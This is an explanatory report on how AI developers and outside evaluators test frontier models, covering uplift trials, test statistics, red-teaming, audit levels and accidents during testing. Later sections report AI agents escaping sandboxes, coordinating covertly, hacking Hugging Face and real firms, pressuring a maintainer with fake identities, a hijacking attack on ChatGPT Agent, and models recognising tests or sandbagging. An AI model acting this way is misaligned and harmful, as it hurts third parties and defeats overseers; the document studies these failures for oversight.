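Stand-in tasks are mostly written questions or computer work, and a person who gets a correct answer from an AI model may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards. They call the study the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

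On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI help succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to rule out a real effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from a drop of nine percentage points in the success rate to a rise of six, which would nearly double it. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had. But a very large benefit would probably have shown up. If the models had raised the success rate to 25%, about 19 people in the AI group would have succeeded instead of four.

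The trial is fairly good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Models of that period were already outscoring experts on some written tests, so developers who rely on such tests alone may overestimate the danger.

The result may not hold for later models. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the models in the trial, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. The volunteers were novices, whereas CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, who might benefit more from the same advice. The trial is not direct evidence about CB-2, since its participants were not experts trying to invent something new. Researchers could repeat the trial with newer models, but recruiting people and running the laboratory work take months, and developers may release several models in that time.

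### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of passing all 300 trials. A test with no failures is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate from zero up to about 1%. If a million people then used the product once each, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures.

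When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an estimated upper limit on the failure rate. To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. For harms as serious as a biological weapon, even that rate might be too high.

Running many trials is easier than making them independent. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to hijack Fable 5.1 while the model was operating a computer. The attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), but those attempts covered only 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Repeating a scenario gives a better estimate of how the model handles that scenario, but little evidence about how it handles others. Even if the 14 scenarios had been unrelated and every attack had failed, nearly one in five other scenarios could still have had a weakness.

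### When a test does not resemble real use

All these calculations assume that real use resembles the test, but real attackers adapt. They can also share what they find, so a trick that fails for 299 people may spread to thousands once the 300th gets it to work.

A more unusual problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, for example because a fictional company has an implausible name or a password is too easy to find. If training has rewarded the model for behaving well in situations like these, it may behave well only in them, which would make tests of its tendencies too reassuring. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a developer could produce the same behaviour in a model without meaning to. Tests of ability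 can also go wrong if a model deliberately does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers know that models may recognise when they are being tested. One limitation Anthropic listed in its August risk report was that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11 challenges concerning awareness of its own situation, and the model did better than its predecessor, though inconsistently. The company also ran automated checks for sandbagging, and staff read some transcripts for signs that models knew they were being tested. OpenAI tried to make a test harder to recognise by basing it on its staff's real use of coding models, with simulated responses from the software tools.

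None of these methods can prove that a model behaves the same way when unobserved. A transcript may reveal that a model noticed it was being tested if the model writes about it, but the model may also notice and write nothing. Some of Anthropic's models have caused real incidents during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had left it less certain.

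### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. For the July 2026 edition of its Index, staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each grading the areas they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

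Risk assessment, one of the six areas, covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities, its elicitation, its trials with human participants, and its use of outside testers and reviewers.

| Developer and model | Risk-assessment grade | Published judgement on chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Needs safeguards for known weapons; below the threshold for new ones |
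| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | "High" but below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Below the first threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | "High" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Test results but no risk level |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | F | None |

The judgements in the last column are not comparable, because each company wrote its own thresholds. Gemini stayed below the first threshold, but this does not show that it knows less about biology than Claude. Google DeepMind found that Gemini gave highly accurate and usable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages were not complete enough.

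The grades also have weaknesses. An F may mean that a company ran no tests or that it published none, and the institute concedes that it has trouble telling which. It also had to assume that official reports were truthful. The institute is not a neutral publisher either, since another part of the Index tracks whether companies have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Endorsement does not count towards the risk-assessment grade, and the panel did the grading, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators.

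Experienced readers can also disagree about the same company. The institute put OpenAI ahead of the others on risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outsiders. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's system card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. Both may be right, since a company can run many tests and describe them briefly.

The panel's criticisms of the leading companies are more informative than the difference between a C+ and a D+. No company reported a trial of whether its current flagship model increased people's ability to cause harm, although Anthropic had run one for Opus 4.6. Almost none had their tests reviewed by a genuinely independent party. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished.

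Reed and colleagues looked more closely at how companies report chemical and biological tests. They used STREAM, a checklist McCaslin had helped write. It lists what a reader needs to know to judge a test, such as the number of questions, how the testers graded the answers and how they brought out the model's abilities. They applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because they were among the most detailed available. The checklist did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so Reed and colleagues were surveying common practice more than testing compliance.

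Of the 23 items in Reed and colleagues' summary, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were only partly satisfied, and seven were not satisfied by any. Anthropic, for example, described a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan. Reed and colleagues think a company could publish one example with the sensitive parts removed.

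None of the three companies had stated what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closer with Opus 5.5 because it had already described the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Readers therefore knew what kind of improvement to look for in the next model, but not how much would be enough to reach CB-2.

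## Red-teaming and testing by outsiders

Besides running their own tests, AI developers ask people to attack their models and let outside organisations examine them. How much this achieves depends on what the testers can see, how long they have and what they are allowed to say afterwards.

### From war games to chatbots

The name "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which American officers played the Soviet side against their colleagues. In 2002 the US military ran a large exercise called Millennium Challenge and put Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, in command of the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle to avoid interception, attacked first and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships because they needed a fleet to test other things, and they limited what his side could do. He gave up the role in protest. The rest of the exercise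 taught the organisers little about how the fleet would fare against a determined enemy.

By the 1970s, military "tiger teams" were breaking into American government computers to show that it could be done. Companies now routinely hire penetration testers for the same purpose. Brundage and colleagues point out that these testers do more than work through a checklist. They look for failures nobody expected and chain small weaknesses together, and the company repairs the faults as the testers find them. Some companies also pay "bug bounties" to anyone who reports a flaw.

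AI developers adopted both the name and the method. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the Substack writer miclchen. The flaws these testers find are harder to fix than those in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually correct the mistake. When a tester gets a language model to produce something harmful, the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter because there is no faulty line of code to correct, and either remedy may fail against a slightly different request.

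### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants to release an AI assistant that reads customers' messages and pays their bills. The bank and its red team first agree on what counts as a failure, such as paying somebody the customer never approved, and what the attackers may touch, so that they don't empty a real account.

Then they decide how much access the testers get. The testers could get only what a customer gets, which is realistic for an ordinary thief. They could also get design documents, activity logs and a version without filters, which saves weeks of guessing. This extra access doesn't make the test unfair, because a patient criminal may eventually work out the same things.

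The bank recruits a security engineer and a fraud investigator, and a Polish speaker if it has many Polish customers. They attack the assistant and record every step so that someone else can repeat the attacks. They then rate each fault by how much damage it could do, how often the attack works and how much skill it takes. An attack that works only 5% of the time still matters, because a thief who tries it on 50 accounts can expect to rob two or three of them.

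After the bank repairs the worst faults, the team tries variations on its earlier attacks, because a repair may block only the exact wording the testers reported. This retest is easy to skip when the launch date is close, but without it the bank won't know whether the repairs worked.

A test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 showed how hard it is to judge the severity of a flaw. OpenAI had invited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to attack the product, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found. The team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker take over the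 agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. If the testers had only rated each flaw separately, they might have given both a low priority.

### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

CAISI's team found that attack because its members included people who knew conventional computer security and people who knew AI agents. Experts can also recognise a dangerous answer, while a layperson who gets a model to explain some chemistry may not know whether the explanation is right.

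Experts tend to resemble one another. Williams and Scurrell call this the "familiarity blind spot" in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how AI harms people at different ages. Companies' internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for failures they can imagine. A message that a security researcher recognizes as manipulative may look friendly to a child. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, which few engineers would have been tempted to do.

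A crowd includes more kinds of people than a small team and produces many more ideas. If only one person in 500 would think of a particular attack, a team of ten has about a 2% chance of including such a person, while a crowd of 2,000 has about a 98% chance. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI used a public platform, Gray Swan Arena, when testing GPT-5. However, a company cannot safely give thousands of strangers its source code or a version of the model without safeguards, so a crowd of any size will miss flaws that can be found only by reading the code. The company also has to sort through many reports of the same fault.

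Automated attackers are the cheapest to rerun. Each time a company changes a model, it can repeat thousands of attacks to check that earlier fixes still work. The attacks can be repetitive, as in the Anthropic test, where 2,800 attempts covered just 14 scenarios. Automated testing also needs a way to judge whether an attack succeeded, and an AI judge may share the attacker's blind spots.

Williams and Scurrell propose combining automated simulations with expert red-teaming, then monitoring products after release. Monitoring matters for harms that build up slowly. A two-week red-team exercise can check whether a chatbot gives a distressed teenager bad advice, but not whether the teenager comes to depend on it over six months.

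### Whether red-teaming is for show

Critics suspect that some companies red-team mainly to be able to say they did. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible, and that competition leaves less time for attacks. Their argument rests largely on commercial incentives and on harms that testing failed to catch. This evidence makes the charge plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular campaign was insincere, because a sincere team can also miss things.

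The best reply is that red teams keep finding faults that the developer's other tests missed. Besides the two flaws CAISI found, Britain's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. According to TMCnet, OpenAI responded by retraining models and changing its engineering and policy enforcement. OpenAI is the source for both accounts and has an interest in publicizing problems it fixed. Still, it named the testers and admitted a serious flaw in one of its main products, which it would not have needed to do if the testing were only for show.

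An outsider judging a red-teaming campaign should look at what the company did with the results. A red team that reports after the launch cannot have affected it. If the company decided beforehand which findings would delay release, it will find them harder to explain away later. The outsider should also check who chose the targets, whether anyone retested the repairs, and whether the company changed the rules once the attackers began to win, as the organisers of Millennium Challenge did. The number of attacks, which companies like to publish, is much less informative because the attacks may all have targeted the strongest part of the system.

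### What outside testers receive

A company can give outside testers an early version of a model, which leaves time to fix problems, or the finished version. The British institute received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while OpenAI gave testers of GPT-5 both early versions and final candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Outsiders who want to measure a model's full abilities need its safeguards turned off. Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters for outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI went further with GPT-5 by also offering a helpful-only version. Testing without safeguards is also risky. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners.

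Internal records help a tester interpret what the model does. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR could check the first three itself, but had to trust OpenAI more on the questionnaire answers.

Testers also need to keep their test questions secret. A company that sees them may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, which would make the next score less meaningful. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's tests without permission. In August 2026, Google tried out a technical solution with AVERI, a nonprofit founded by Brundage that works on AI auditing. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google's staff said the company "cannot see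 the evaluator's test prompts".

Outside testers' freedom to publish varies a great deal. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, a condition METR disclosed at the top of the post. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what its system cards say about outside tests. Google DeepMind's staff wrote the summary of outside findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not name the testers, so readers could not ask the testers whether it was fair.

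Outsiders sometimes publish criticism of a developer's safety claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed the chapter on the danger of AI systems automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

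A company can influence an evaluator's report without asking for anything. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the confidential details OpenAI had redacted, its feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also admitted, with a candour that makes them easier to trust, that the fear of deterring companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

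Payment also gives outside testers a conflict of interest. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers. According to the website of Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI offers funding or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the results. Testers may still hope for another contract. METR avoids part of this conflict by refusing payment, but it accepts free use of the models and cannot do most of this work if companies stop inviting it.

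### How long testers get

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. miclchen compiled a list of the access periods that companies and evaluators had made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, although the list quotes the original system cards and reports. The numbers of working days in the last column are approximate.

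| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
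| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

None of these periods reaches 20 days. GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether METR had access for that whole time. Giving evaluators little time is not always negligent, because those who tested a model's predecessor can reuse much of their work, and a week may be enough to rerun a familiar set of tests.

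Outside testers rarely have enough time when something unexpected turns up. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic, to its credit, reported this in its system card, but it released the model on 5 February without the assessment.

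The published testing periods may not be typical, because many companies disclose none. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest outside test lasted more than five weeks, and Google DeepMind said its longest lasted between three and five weeks. Both reported periods are longer than most in the table, but outsiders can't check them because neither company named its testers.

### When rivals test each other

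In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models with some safeguards relaxed, and published their results in August. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests.

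A rival has expertise that few outsiders can match, and it runs tests that the other company did not have in mind when it trained its model. Neither company did better on everything, which makes the results more believable. But each knew the other was writing about its products at the same time, so both had a reason to be polite. The arrangement works best for models already on sale, because a company is unlikely to show a competitor its next one. Brundage and colleagues consider the exercise promising but at an early stage compared with established kinds of inspection.

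### Four levels of audit

Most outside tests examine a model, but many of the risks come from how the company that develops it behaves. An evaluator could correctly conclude that a public chatbot is well protected while the company's engineers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats one part as if it represented the whole. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much it could have missed.

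| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
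| AAL-3 | Years; every model, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

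At AAL-1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they rerun some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they would watch the company make major decisions, and they would need funding from someone other than the company. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and would suit a treaty between countries that expect each other to cheat.

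Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, they thought, AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but cost is a weak objection to the lower levels. The Illinois audit law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost any of them less than 0.2% of that revenue.

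Even with better access, testers may learn little about how a model behaves in real use, a problem that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raised in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But an auditor with access to internal records could at least compare the test results with what the model has done in the company's daily work.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

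Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that embedded testers should have no other significant business with the company they examine. The letter also called for independent control over findings and protection from retaliation.

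The hardest negotiations were over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies' worry is reasonable, since people may need commercially valuable details of how a model was trained to judge its risks. But a company could also cite trade secrets to remove a passage because it is embarrassing.

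Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the most substantial result so far. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

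Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some of the people best placed to catch an error about weapons are therefore less free to report it than METR is, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access.

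METR's access goes beyond AAL-1 and resembles AAL-2 in several ways, but it falls short of AAL-3, which would include access to the architecture and the authority to examine anything. Six people may also struggle with the volume. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up.

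OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are good enough. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data and the engineers responsible.

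The rules on what Apollo may repeat are strict. If an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was broken for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI withhold information that outsiders could learn only from its staff.

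In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement did not fulfil Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers also saw the plan as a retreat. OpenAI had recently fired them for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce may return in early 2027 with broader access. For now, Mowshowitz notes, none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

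## Accidents caused by the tests themselves

Testing a dangerous system can cause harm because the testers usually have to create some of the danger. Doctors cannot learn how people react to a drug without giving it to someone, and an AI developer cannot learn how well a model can hack without letting it hack something. Testers often switch off protections that would hide the result, and then depend on the ones that remain.

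### The turbine test at Chernobyl

In April 1986, engineers at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine wanted to check a safety feature of reactor 4. Electric pumps kept the reactor's cooling water moving. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need about a minute to take over. The engineers hoped that the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while without steam, could power the pumps in the meantime.

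They planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more. But the grid controller in Kyiv needed the plant's electricity and delayed the test by about nine hours, which left it to a night shift with little time to prepare. The operators then let the power drop almost to zero. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction, had built up in the fuel. To compensate, they pulled out nearly all the control rods, which also absorb neutrons, but they could raise the power to only 200 megawatts. They ran the test anyway. They had also blocked an automatic shutdown so that they could repeat the test if it failed.

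The pumps slowed with the turbine, and more of the water turned to steam. In this type of reactor, steam raises the power because it absorbs fewer neutrons than water, and the extra power makes more steam. An operator pressed the emergency button to push the control rods back in. Graphite sections below the rods' absorbing parts pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 other people died of radiation sickness within months.

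Soviet officials first blamed the operators, but in 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. Engineers at another plant had noticed the control rods' dangerous effect in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The planners had treated the test as an electrical matter and had not asked the reactor's designers to review it. The 700-megawatt minimum might still have prevented the accident if the plan had required the operators to abandon the test below that power. Soviet engineers later modified the rods in similar reactors and made the emergency shutdown faster.

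### Six volunteers in London

In March 2006, a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave people a drug called TGN1412 for the first time. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, which help direct the immune system. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less.

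That margin offered little protection, because some of the monkeys' T cells lack the receptor on which the drug acts. In people, even the small dose was enough to occupy about 90% of these receptors.

Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes, but symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, and by then the staff had treated nearly everyone. All six men given the drug suffered multiple organ failure. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. If the staff had waited a day after treating the first man, the other five would not have received the drug.

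Britain's drug regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial. In December 2006 a government-appointed expert group recommended giving such drugs to one person first and watching for a reaction before treating the next. It also advised researchers to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people and to start with either that dose or one based on animal tests, whichever was lower. European guidance adopted both recommendations in 2007. A Russian trial later tested the same antibody under another name, starting at a dose a thousand times lower, and the volunteers had no such reaction.

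Despite these rules, another accident happened in Rennes, France, in January 2016, during a trial of a different drug. One evening a volunteer went to hospital, and the next morning the staff gave the other five men in his group another dose. The first man died, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms. European regulators revised their guidance the following year to ask for clearer rules on when to stop a trial.

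### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. It had turned off several protections included in the customer versions of its models, and it relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had tested the sandbox, but the models found previously unknown flaws in supporting software and escaped. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on this test.

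The models worked as many separate agents, which OpenAI intended to isolate from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own commands on its servers and obtained passwords and some private data.

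OpenAI says the main cause of the attack was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

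Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. The test's creators had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell whether a given flaw can be exploited.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the same hacking test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later, although the leaders handling the problem had not grasped the importance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw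 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the published account comes mainly from OpenAI.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after a new alarm, and disclosed this publicly a day later.

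OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident closely, and the monitors might do worse on other kinds of misbehaviour.

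### An internet connection nobody had checked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs where Claude could have reached the internet. The six runs made up three incidents.

In each run, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching these runs closely enough to notice.

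Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

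Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by its models, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what it wrote. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had also cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran that test from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

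The September investigation also revealed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering records for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, so Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. Rep. Casar had already criticised the delay in finding the first three. In a letter to Anthropic, his office argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The criticism seems fair,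 since Anthropic began looking only after a competitor's announcement.

Meta and Google also reported breaches in tests that Irregular ran. According to the website ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator had given the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also made changes inside that company's systems.

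Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports that Irregular blamed human oversight and argued that a full test of hacking ability requires internet access. Some tests may require it, because human hackers use the internet too, but that does not excuse the tests of Claude, in which Anthropic had not meant to allow any access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for the industry to discuss common standards for internet access during tests.

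### When the testers allowed internet access

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It had deliberately opened the internet connection and turned off the developers' filters to give the models the same resources as a capable human attacker.

In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge, who refused to accept it. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

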